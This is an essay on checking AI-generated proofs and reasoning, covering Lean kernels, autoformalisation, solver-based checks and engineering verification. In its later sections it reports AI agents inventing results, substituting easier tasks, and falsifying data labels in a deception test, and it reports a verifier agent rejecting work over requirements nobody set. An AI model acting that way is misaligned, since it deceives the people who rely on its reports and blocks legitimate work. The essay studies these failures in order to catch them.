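A June presentation by Lean (2026) had argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. But both kernels accepted the invalid Collatz proof. Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the whole approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). Lean stores large proof terms so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had let through.

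In his account of the bug, published on 1 August, de Moura replies to Paulson without naming him. He writes that after the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

This partly answers the claim that a second checker adds nothing. The search looked for faults in one kernel, and the other turned out not to share them. Someone who wants to pass off a false proof can look for faults in both, as the Collatz proof shows. A case where nanoda stopped a false theorem that someone had submitted in earnest would be the most direct answer to Paulson, but the search did not involve one. It does establish that a forger needs two separate bugs that a single proof can exploit together, and that users have to keep both checkers current.

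Paulson's other complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's developers construct complicated data types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake there can't produce a false theorem. Lean's developers have since moved somewhat towards this view. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, and Breitner has written a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types, including nested ones, from five basic ones. For anyone worried about soundness, Paulson's first choice would be another small system, such as HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct.

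### Kernels with their own proofs

Lean gained something similar in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean that has a proof of its consistency. Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means we can interpret its types as sets and its theorems as true statements about them. A contradiction is never true, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that Kumar's proof exploited. The kernel is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

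The proof has two limits. It assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. A bug in that kernel could have caused it to accept a faulty proof about con-leche. Even then, con-leche would accept a false theorem only if con-leche also had a real flaw and the theorem exploited it.

A correct program can still give wrong results if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, and used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two programs use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. The command `lake check --paranoid` now checks a project with five kernels: con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel, nanoda, and lean4lean, whose verification is still under way.

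Large projects are also difficult to check. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels won't handle projects as large as those people are now proposing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, except those at the negative even numbers, lies on one vertical line in the complex plane. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

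No referee could have read that, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by going through Buzzard's four questions.

The statement was the easy part because Mathlib already had one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it sixteen months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. They had good reason to be careful, since a version that did not exclude the negative even numbers would be false, much like Buzzard's version of Fermat.

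Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the raw proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, one of the releases with the bug Ilunga found, which is a good reason to do more than compile the code. To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, the community wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two separate tools found an exact match.

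Several kernels then checked the raw proof. Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Claude helped write both the proof and con-leche, so the results from the official kernel and nanoda, which have other authors, are especially valuable. An error in the proof would now have to go undetected by all of them. Torres describes Alpöge's result as the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, whereas the communities' certificate refers only to the ordinary one.

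None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote *Proofs and Prompts*, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he has not studied the arguments himself. The comparison is partly fair, because a person who trusts Lean relies on a proof they haven't followed step by step. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, which is rarely true of an expert's opinion.

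Machine-checked proofs also rely on axioms, which most mathematicians can accept with little difficulty. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner which shows that ordinary set theory translates into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that a version of this logic translates back into set theory with some additional, very large infinite sets. For a user who accepts those foundations, a proof that passes Lean's checker guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the checker is sound.

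## Can reasoning written in ordinary language be checked by formal logic?

A proof assistant or logic solver can check reasoning in ordinary language only after a person or a language model has translated it into formulas. The translation sometimes changes the meaning, and the program can't detect this because its input contains only the formulas.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, an AI system is given a correct formal statement of a theorem and has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, perhaps with a written proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text, including its arguments, into a formal language without changing the meaning, and only this task tests the argument the author wrote.

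### A correct Lean proof from a wrong argument

Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the written proof is wrong. It gives p a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and concludes that p is nonnegative because both factors are. But at x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The double root is at 1, and the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The reason given for the conclusion is also false, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

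A user gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. The written version still contained both errors.

The request almost guarantees this outcome. The system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean will never accept a faithful translation of a false step, so the system can finish only by finding a different proof. A reply that the factorisation was wrong would have counted as a failure, although the author would have learned more from it.

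Correct arguments can change in translation too. Another of the examples is a proof that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The Lean version skips this step and shows directly that the diagonal sum equals the sum of the squares of A's entries. Both proofs are correct, but Lean has not checked the change of coordinates.

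### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code

OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper with Lean code that it describes as formalizations of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found that some intermediate steps differ.

One of these steps concerns an equation in which a known function F determines an unknown function. The paper's estimate bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest estimate in the code needs the first m + 5 derivatives.

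The difference comes from how each argument adds up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and one derivative of F is needed to offset this. The remaining derivatives must make the waves shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The paper uses three derivatives for this, so its terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and the code uses four.

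The mismatch is not evidence of an error in the paper. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where any power above two gives a finite sum, so three derivatives should be enough if the paper's bound on the enlargement is right. But Lean has checked only the weaker estimate, so a reader has to work through the sum to confirm this. The extra derivative probably doesn't affect the main theorem, because F has derivatives of every order. Someone who applied the four-derivative estimate to a less smooth function would be relying on the paper alone.

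The other, larger mismatch is in an estimate involving pressure. The code proves a different bound by a different argument, partly because it avoids a theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare.

The Lean theorem has its own complete proof, so these mismatches do not weaken it. But Lean has not checked the steps of the written proof, so the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. The mismatches do not show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. They discuss only two mismatches in detail, so it is unclear how much of the paper the code follows.

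### What the halting-problem result means

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

One difficulty is that a step in ordinary-language reasoning can rest on a hidden assumption. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the step assumes that r exists, which is true only if n exists.

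If the equation is x + y − n = 0, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so no number n fits the definition and r does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A straightforward translation therefore makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

Anyone can settle that case by looking at it, but no program can settle every case for equations with nine or more unknowns besides n. Even for a single value of n, deciding whether a solution exists is in general as hard as the halting problem. Deciding whether some n has no solution may require checking every n in turn, so even a machine that completed each check instantly might never finish.

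This result concerns the worst cases in an infinite family. It doesn't show that ordinary texts often contain such definitions, or that any particular sentence is hard to translate. It also assumes that the translator must either translate each text or declare it untranslatable. A system can avoid the problem by answering "I don't know", or by adding the condition "if such an n exists" to the formal statement.

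Failures in practice are better evidence about ordinary texts. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta had used other AI systems for most of the checks that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined a book for which Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements were done, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book and found that the parts the AI had proved were already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Each of them commented on a single book, and nobody seems to have audited all 26.

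### From everyday reasoning to formulas

Feng and colleagues designed the VERICOT method for arguments outside mathematics. It passes each translated step to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of formulas, including formulas about numbers, can all be true at once.

VERICOT first checks whether a step can be true together with everything established so far. If it can't, the step is a contradiction. VERICOT then checks whether the step could be false while everything established so far is true. If it couldn't, the step follows. Otherwise a language model looks for extra premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge, and the solver repeats the check. VERICOT labels a step "ungrounded" if it still doesn't follow, and "untranslatable" if the model can't express it in the logic.

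The four-step argument that Charlie qualifies for benefits becomes the following, in slightly simplified notation:

| Step | Formula | Premise that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, livesWith(Charlie, Bob), parent(Bob, Charlie) | the same facts, from the question |
| 2 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) for every person x and year y, from common knowledge |
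| 3 | if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then qualifies(x) | the same rule with age(x, 2023) < 21, from the document |
| 4 | qualifies(Charlie) | none |

At step 2, the solver can at first assign Charlie a birth year of 2005 and an age of 40 in 2023, because nothing yet connects birth years with ages. The common-knowledge premise rules this out, but it does not support the altered version of the step, "at most 15".

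The solver can't check whether a premise is true. The model that supplies premises searches for ones that make the step follow, so it could justify "at most 15" by inventing a false fact about people born in 2005. As a safeguard, a language model can judge the premises separately. In a test on tax law, it rated 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

The solver also cannot detect small translation errors. In the published example, the note beside the formula for step 2 reads "charlie age <18", but the formula allows him to be 18. The difference matters because Charlie may have turned 18 in 2023, so "under 18" would not follow.

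Feng and colleagues tested VERICOT on tax-law questions, biomedical questions and artificial puzzles made of simple facts and rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the reasoning and the translations. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed (%) | Right answers overall (%) | Right answers when the reasoning passed (%) | Right answers when it failed (%) |
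|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |
| Biomedical | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| Rule puzzles | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |

On the puzzles, whose sentences are already close to formal logic, passing VERICOT's check is a useful sign that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions, passing hardly changes the chance that the answer is right, and three-quarters of the reasoning doesn't pass. Feng and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of passing reasoning that reaches the right final answer. This doesn't measure how often the steps that VERICOT accepted were valid, which would require experts to read the steps.

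When reasoning failed the check, the researchers also gave the model the problems the solver had found and asked it to try again. On the tax questions, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, but the share of right answers rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. The retries mostly produced reasoning that was easier to verify and did little to improve the answers.

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin) also uses a language model to translate reasoning for Z3 to check. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for puzzles in which a statement may be true, false or unknown. A model tries to prove both the statement and its opposite, and Lean checks each proof. Lean can't check the reasoning for "unknown" this way, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. An SMT solver can often settle such a puzzle by finding one case in which the statement is true and another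 in which it is false.

### When one sentence has several translations

Errors in these systems come mainly from the language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a solver-based program that checks whether a model's output follows its instructions. The program wrongly accepted 23 outputs, all because GPT-4.1 altered them when passing them to the checker. It wrongly rejected 18 others, also because of mistakes by the model, such as adding a requirement that was not in the instructions.

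A careful reader could in principle catch such slips by comparing the formula with the text. Ambiguity is harder to catch because two formulas may both be reasonable. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may formalize one reading without flagging the ambiguity. One of its examples is a rule that an infusion pump must sound an alarm if a bolus (a single large dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. The rule doesn't specify whether to count only the bolus or everything infused so far. If a patient has received 350 mL before the bolus and 100 mL during it, the alarm sounds only if the rule counts everything.

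A common remedy is to translate a sentence many times and keep the most frequent formula. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) reports that this produced an unsafe formula for 5 of 20 security rules at Amazon. One of the paper's examples is the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A model might translate this as requiring security certificates on both sides, certificates and a signed token, or any valid credentials. If the company intended one of the stricter rules, a program that accepted any valid credentials would let through requests that violate it.

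Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the formulas from strictest to loosest and have a language model judge the difference between each formula and the next. For example, to move from certificates to any valid credentials, the model must decide whether the newly allowed requests would still count as authenticated. This method produced no unsafe formulas in the 20 cases, but a method with a true failure rate of 10% could easily do the same by chance. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe formulas in 152 further statements, and there may be more, because they inspected only those another model had flagged.

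Two other methods test the translation itself. *SymDiag* (2026) makes two versions of each step and flags any step where the two conflict. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a formula only if it is equivalent to a reading derived by linguistic analysis, and abstains if the result is inconclusive. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that people would accept every reading the analysis derives.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

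Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written rules. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into formal rules and a list of variables. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer is responsible for reviewing the rules. To help with this, an automatic report links each rule to the sentences it came from.

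AWS's Automated Reasoning checks use several language models to translate a chatbot's exchange with a user into formal logic, which an SMT solver then tests. In an example from *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. If an employee mentions working full-time for 18 months and the chatbot answers that they are eligible, the answer is "valid". If the employee says "2 years" instead, the models may fail to convert this to 24 months when the variable for length of service is poorly described. AWS therefore advises customers who trust their rules to look for translation errors first.

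The verdict also depends on what the formal rule leaves out. The parental-leave rule gives a sufficient condition for eligibility but doesn't make anyone ineligible. If it were the only rule, the service could not reject a chatbot's claim that an employee of three months was eligible. It would return "satisfiable", meaning the claim could be true or false.

A "valid" verdict covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid and list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated. The service doesn't block answers itself, so the customer's software has to handle the result.

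An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, show how a solver can find a case that language models miss. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that the money isn't enough. Two Claude models accepted the reply. With the normal senior discount, the visit costs $35.75, which is too much. But the visitor can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using them reduces the discount and raises the fee to $38.125, but $15 of that fee can be covered by credits costing $9. The visitor therefore spends $32.125 before tax and $35.34 with the 10% tax, which is within the $35.40 available.

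This result depends on how the service translated one phrase. The park charges tax on "the final expense", which the service took to mean the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the phrase means the $38.125 fee, the tax is $3.81 and the total is $35.94, so the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic is correct under either reading.

### What the 99% figure covers

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, published when the service launched in August 2025, did not define the accuracy in its title. An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% "soundness". They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%.

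In the test, the service checked 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, making 1,689 decisions. It approved answers in 179 of these decisions, 10 of them wrongly, so its soundness (the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals) was 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and only 42.4% of all its decisions were correct. The table compares it with language models that judged the same answers directly.

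| Method | Wrong approvals among all decisions (%) | Wrong approvals among approvals (%) | Valid answers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 0.6 | 5.6 | 14.9 |
| Three AI judges, all must approve | 1.8 | 7.6 | 32.4 |
| One AI judge with extended thinking | 2.9 | 7.3 | 55.0 |

The middle column is the relevant one for a customer who receives an approved answer. The service is only slightly better than a single AI judge on that measure, and with 10 wrong approvals the difference could be due to chance. Most of the service's advantage in soundness comes from approving fewer answers.

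An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that companies want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. They add that an answer without approval can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. On documents from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the service itself approved the answers, so the increase doesn't show how many of the revised answers were right.

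The main test used rules that nobody had reviewed, but in a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. The automatic translation had turned a general statement into a rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated never get a refund. Elsewhere the policy allows refunds for some of these passengers, including those denied boarding, so the formal rules contradicted each other. After the corrections, wrong approvals fell from 2 of 13 to 0 of 20, and the share of valid statements that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. About two-thirds of the test statements had been used in making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

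Independent tests of the service are hard to find, and outsiders can't repeat the main one because its questions aren't public. An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may differ. A company that wants to know how the service performs on its own rules would have to collect real chatbot answers and have experts judge them.

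## How are steps checked in science and engineering?

Scientists and engineers can often test a step without translating it into logic. They can check its units, run the code again, simulate the design, or build it and take measurements. These checks get stronger roughly in that order, because each depends less than the one before on the original calculation being right.

Ding and colleagues rank checks differently in their survey of research agents. They use eight levels, based on how reliably a pass means that the claim is true and how hard it is for an AI system to pass by cheating. Formal proof comes first, tests that run code come second, and simulators and physical instruments share third place. That order suits a reader who suspects cheating, but running the code again will not reveal any honest mistake in the code itself.

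### A beam with the right units and the wrong load

Suppose an AI system has to decide whether a steel beam can carry a hoist. The beam is 6 metres long and rests on a support at each end. The loaded hoist hangs from the middle and pulls down with 20 kilonewtons, the weight of about two tonnes. The system treats this load as if it were spread evenly along the beam, which gives w = 20/6 = 3.33 kN per metre. It then uses the standard formula for the largest bending moment, the turning effect that the beam has to resist:

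M = wL²/8 = 3.33 × 6² / 8 = 15 kN·m.

The beam's section modulus, which measures how well its cross-section resists bending, is 100 cm³. Dividing the moment by this gives a stress of 150 megapascals (MPa). The steel starts to bend permanently at 275 MPa, so the beam seems to have a wide margin.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula is for the wrong load case. For a load P at the middle of the beam, the largest moment is PL/4, or 30 kN·m. The stress is then 300 MPa, even without counting the beam's own weight, so the beam bends permanently.

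Both formulas give an answer in kilonewton-metres, so a units check can't distinguish dividing by 8 from dividing by 4. It would only catch an error that changes the units, such as a missing square on the length, which would leave the answer in kilonewtons. Checking that the forces balance doesn't reveal the wrong divisor either, because each support carries 10 kN in both cases.

| Check | Result for the faulty calculation | Other errors it misses |
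|---|---|---|
| Units and balance of forces | passes | wrong constants and wrong input values |
| Running the calculation again | passes, with 15 kN·m every time | any mistake in the code or data that both runs share |
| Simulation | passes if the engineer enters the same spread load, fails if the load is at the hook | anything the simulation leaves out, such as a bad weld |
| Load test | fails if the test load hangs from the hook | conditions nobody tested, and slow damage such as fatigue |

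An engineer could do the load test safely with a quarter of the weight. With 5 kN on the hook, a strain gauge at the middle of the beam would show a stress of 75 MPa, twice the 37.5 MPa that the calculation predicts. But if the engineer laid 5 kN of sandbags evenly along the beam, the reading would match the prediction. Even a physical test can miss an error if its design repeats the assumption that caused it.

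### Running an analysis again

Most AI research systems come with code that outsiders can run, but not with what they need to repeat the published results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so that it makes the same ones again.)

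Repeating a published result is also a less strict test of an AI system than repairing a bug in a standard software benchmark. The benchmark comes with tests that people have already written and specifies the exact version of every program involved, and a plausible but wrong repair should fail. A published accuracy of, say, 0.91 has none of these safeguards. It depends on how the researchers divided and prepared their data and how they defined accuracy, and the paper may not explain all of this. A wrong reconstruction of the method can pass if it happens to score close to 0.91.

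Ding and colleagues report success rates often between 20% and 50% on benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce published research. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the rates. Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, had coding agents reproduce social-science findings from the original data and code. The agents scored well on having the files and scripts present but struggled to get the results right. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.5, which was strong at coding and data analysis but weaker at carrying out a scientific project from start to finish.

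Reproducing a result exactly is weak evidence that a method works if the system ran the experiment many times and reported the best run. Suppose a method has no effect, but each attempt has a 5% chance of looking like a success. The chance of at least one apparent success in 20 attempts is 64%. An outsider who reruns the successful attempt with its original random seed will get exactly the published number. Rerunning it with new seeds or checking a record of the other 19 attempts would probably show that the success was luck.

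### Did anyone compute the result?

Ding and colleagues describe agents that report results that do not come from any run. The agents invent a number or copy it from the paper they were supposed to reproduce. A grader who reads only the write-up will accept the number, and the code released with it may look reasonable. To catch the fabrication, the grader needs to compare the number with a log of the run, with its seed and output file.

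Agents also sometimes replace the task with an easier one. For example, an agent might test a method on part of the data and report the score as if it covered all of it. The reported score then matches the one in a genuine log. The grader can prevent this by choosing the data, the measure and the success threshold before the run, and keeping them where the agent can't change them.

A log is also of little use if the agent has altered the data. According to the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, caught GPT-6 Astra falsifying data labels in a simulated research task 0.17% of the time. Anyone who reran the analysis with the false labels would get the same false result, so they would have to compare the labels with the originals to find the error.

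When a long analysis goes wrong, people need a way to find the faulty step. Provenance software helps by recording which program and data produced each intermediate file. In 2014 Missier and colleagues showed how to compare the records of an original run and a failed reproduction to find where they diverge. But the software does not record steps that an AI agent takes outside it, and the reason an agent logs for a decision may not be the reason it acted on. Logs can also be hard to interpret. In 2025 tests cited by Ding and colleagues, leading models were given records of several agents working together and identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time.

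### Scripts that pass inspection and fail when run

Running a program in a specialised engineering tool can be slow, so some researchers try to predict beforehand whether the program will work. Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging*, did this for chip design. GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o wrote Python scripts for OpenROAD, an open-source program for laying out chips. Each script has to reach every object it uses by a valid route. For example, to work on a net (a set of connected points in the circuit), it has to get the design, then the block that contains the net, then the net.

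A language model turns the user's request into a diagram of these dependencies. The verifier then checks the script in four stages:

1. It checks that the script is valid Python.
2. It checks that the script obtains objects in the right order.
3. It compares the commands with OpenROAD's documented ones.
4. A language model judges whether the script does the whole task.

If a stage fails, the system repairs the part of the script that caused the problem. With GPT-4.1-mini, 82.5% of scripts for single-step tasks then ran successfully, compared with 76.0% for a system that ran each script in OpenROAD and used the error messages to repair it. The new method also needed one OpenROAD run per task instead of 1.77. Jayasuriya and colleagues describe this as a reduction of more than half, from 248 runs in total to 120, but dividing those totals by the runs per task gives 140 tasks for the older method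 and 120 for theirs, so the saving per task is 44%.

In a further test, 20% of the scripts that the verifier accepted still failed in OpenROAD. Jayasuriya and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted scripts that fail, not the share of faulty scripts that the verifier accepts. That second share could be much higher or lower, depending on how many of the scripts were faulty.

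To reduce these failures, the researchers gave each accepted script an uncertainty score. The score rises if the script has commands that OpenROAD may not support, if repeated repairs made little progress, or if the verifier lacked the information to check many of the commands. Filtering out scripts with high scores lowered the failure rate among accepted scripts from 20% to 6.7%.

It is unclear how much the earlier stages add to the language model's judgement. In the published comparison, the language-model judge and the full verifier had the same precision, 84.9%, but the full verifier rejected 9% of working scripts, while the judge accepted all of them. The judge may have received only scripts that had already passed the other stages, which would bias the comparison against the full verifier.

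In all these figures, a script counts as successful if it runs for up to 120 seconds without an error, even if it does the wrong thing, such as listing the shortest wires on a chip instead of the longest. The dependency diagram is not a reliable safeguard, because a model draws it from the request, which the model may misread. For requests of more than 25 words, the diagram exactly matched one reconstructed from working code only 31% of the time.

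### Proving that a program meets its specification

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries, but a proof can cover every possible input. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that a programmer can write a program in Lean, state properties it should have, and prove them. Lean's kernel then checks the proof as it would check the proof of a theorem.

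A program that limits the command sent to a valve might take a whole number x and return 0 if x is below 0, 100 if x is above 100, and x otherwise. Its specification might be that the output is always from 0 to 100. The proof that the program meets this specification has one case for each branch. In the first two cases, the output is 0 or 100, which are both allowed. In the third, the program has already checked that x is neither below 0 nor above 100, so returning x is also allowed. The three cases cover every whole number, including those a tester might not try.

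The specification is too weak, however, because a program that always returned 50 would also satisfy it. The engineer could add a second condition, that the program returns any x from 0 to 100 unchanged. The program could still return 0 when x is 150, which would close the valve when it should be fully open. A third condition, that a larger x never gives a smaller output, rules this out. Since an input of 100 gives 100, an input of 150 must then give at least 100, and the first condition doesn't allow more. Together the three conditions fix the output for every x. They don't establish that opening the valve fully is safe, or that the valve moves when it receives the command.

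AI systems can write both a program and a proof that it meets its specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for both. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools find much of each proof automatically, while Verus verifies programs written in Rust. These results are more than a year old, and the Lean figure in particular must be out of date now that AI systems write Lean proofs millions of lines long. The results also measure only whether a program meets the specification it was given.

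Aviation rules already separate evidence about a program from trust in its author. In a 2017 circular, AC 20-115D, the US Federal Aviation Administration recognised the industry standard DO-178C as an acceptable way to meet its requirements for airborne software. The standard requires developers to trace requirements to the code and to tests. If a failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome on its own, and someone other than the author must do many of the checks. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some of the testing.

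DO-178C dates from 2011, before language models could write useful code, but its rules for software tools are relevant to them. If a tool replaces a required activity and nobody verifies its output, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the job. A developer would struggle to do that for a language model, whose output can change from one run to the next. It is more practical to verify everything the model writes, as with code written by a person. The model's explanation of why its code is correct might help a reviewer, but it would not replace the required evidence.

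### What a simulation leaves out

The mistake in the beam calculation was in how the system set up the problem, so a simulation with the same setup would repeat it. In *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Niyato and colleagues (2026) had an AI verifier look for mistakes in the setup of a scheduling problem. In the problem, two drones collect finished products from six factory stations. While a drone is at a station, it can also process data from the station's sensors or send the data to the cloud. One agent wrote the equations in steps, and the verifier, a second agent, accepted or rejected each step. Both agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but had separate instructions and memories.

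The researchers ran this procedure six times, and the verifier made 73 decisions.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 35 | 4 |
| Invalid steps | 1 | 33 |

One false acceptance in 34 is a rate of 2.9%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors the verifier misses runs from about 0.07% to 15%. The interval assumes that the cases are independent, but they all came from one problem, and some were repeated attempts at the same step. The verifier's reliability on other problems is therefore even less certain.

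The error it accepted is serious for a schedule. The equations added up all the computing a task received during the mission, but did not require the work to be finished before the task counted as complete. A task that needs 10 units of computing could therefore count as complete after 15 seconds, with only 4 units done and the other 6 scheduled for later. The totals would still be correct and the units of measurement consistent. Each run ended with six accepted steps, so one of the six finished formulations presumably contained this error. A false acceptance rate of 3% per invalid step can therefore leave a flaw in a much larger share of complete answers.

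The verifier's four false rejections were based on requirements that were not in the request. In two cases it required the equations to be in a linear form, which some solvers need. In another it required a variable that was not mathematically necessary, and the last rejection was mainly over notation and details such as whether a coefficient could be zero.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a program to schedule the drones and tested it in simulation, where it met every deadline, but the conditions were easy. Each simulated mission had 1,920 tasks, which needed about 61 units of computing per second on average. The sensor devices at the six stations could together supply 1,800 units per second, about 29 times as much, without help from the drones or the cloud. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they did not design the simulation as a stress test. A factory with busier devices would need another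 test before relying on the schedule.

Simulators that learn from data can also violate physical laws that their designers never built in. Ding and colleagues point out that a learned weather model may, for this reason, assign high confidence to a forecast that violates a conservation law. A simple mass or energy balance could catch that error, although it is generally a much weaker check than a good simulation.

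Some social scientists use language models to simulate people in experiments. Ding and colleagues cite replication studies by Cui and colleagues (2024), in which the simulated effects were in the right direction but consistently too large. Anyone who repeated such an experiment from a complete log would get the same inflated effect. To find the error, they would have to compare the result with data from real people.

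### What an experiment can settle

An experiment provides a measurement that does not depend on the AI system's calculations. In the robotic laboratory of MacLeod and colleagues (2019), for example, a program chose the composition and processing of thin films, robots made the films, and instruments measured how easily electric charge moved through them. These measurements determined whether a film was good, however promising it had looked beforehand.

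An experimental result depends on the accuracy of the instruments and on how their readings are interpreted. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified its products. Even when a laboratory measures a film correctly, the relationship it finds between composition and performance may not hold outside the range it tested.

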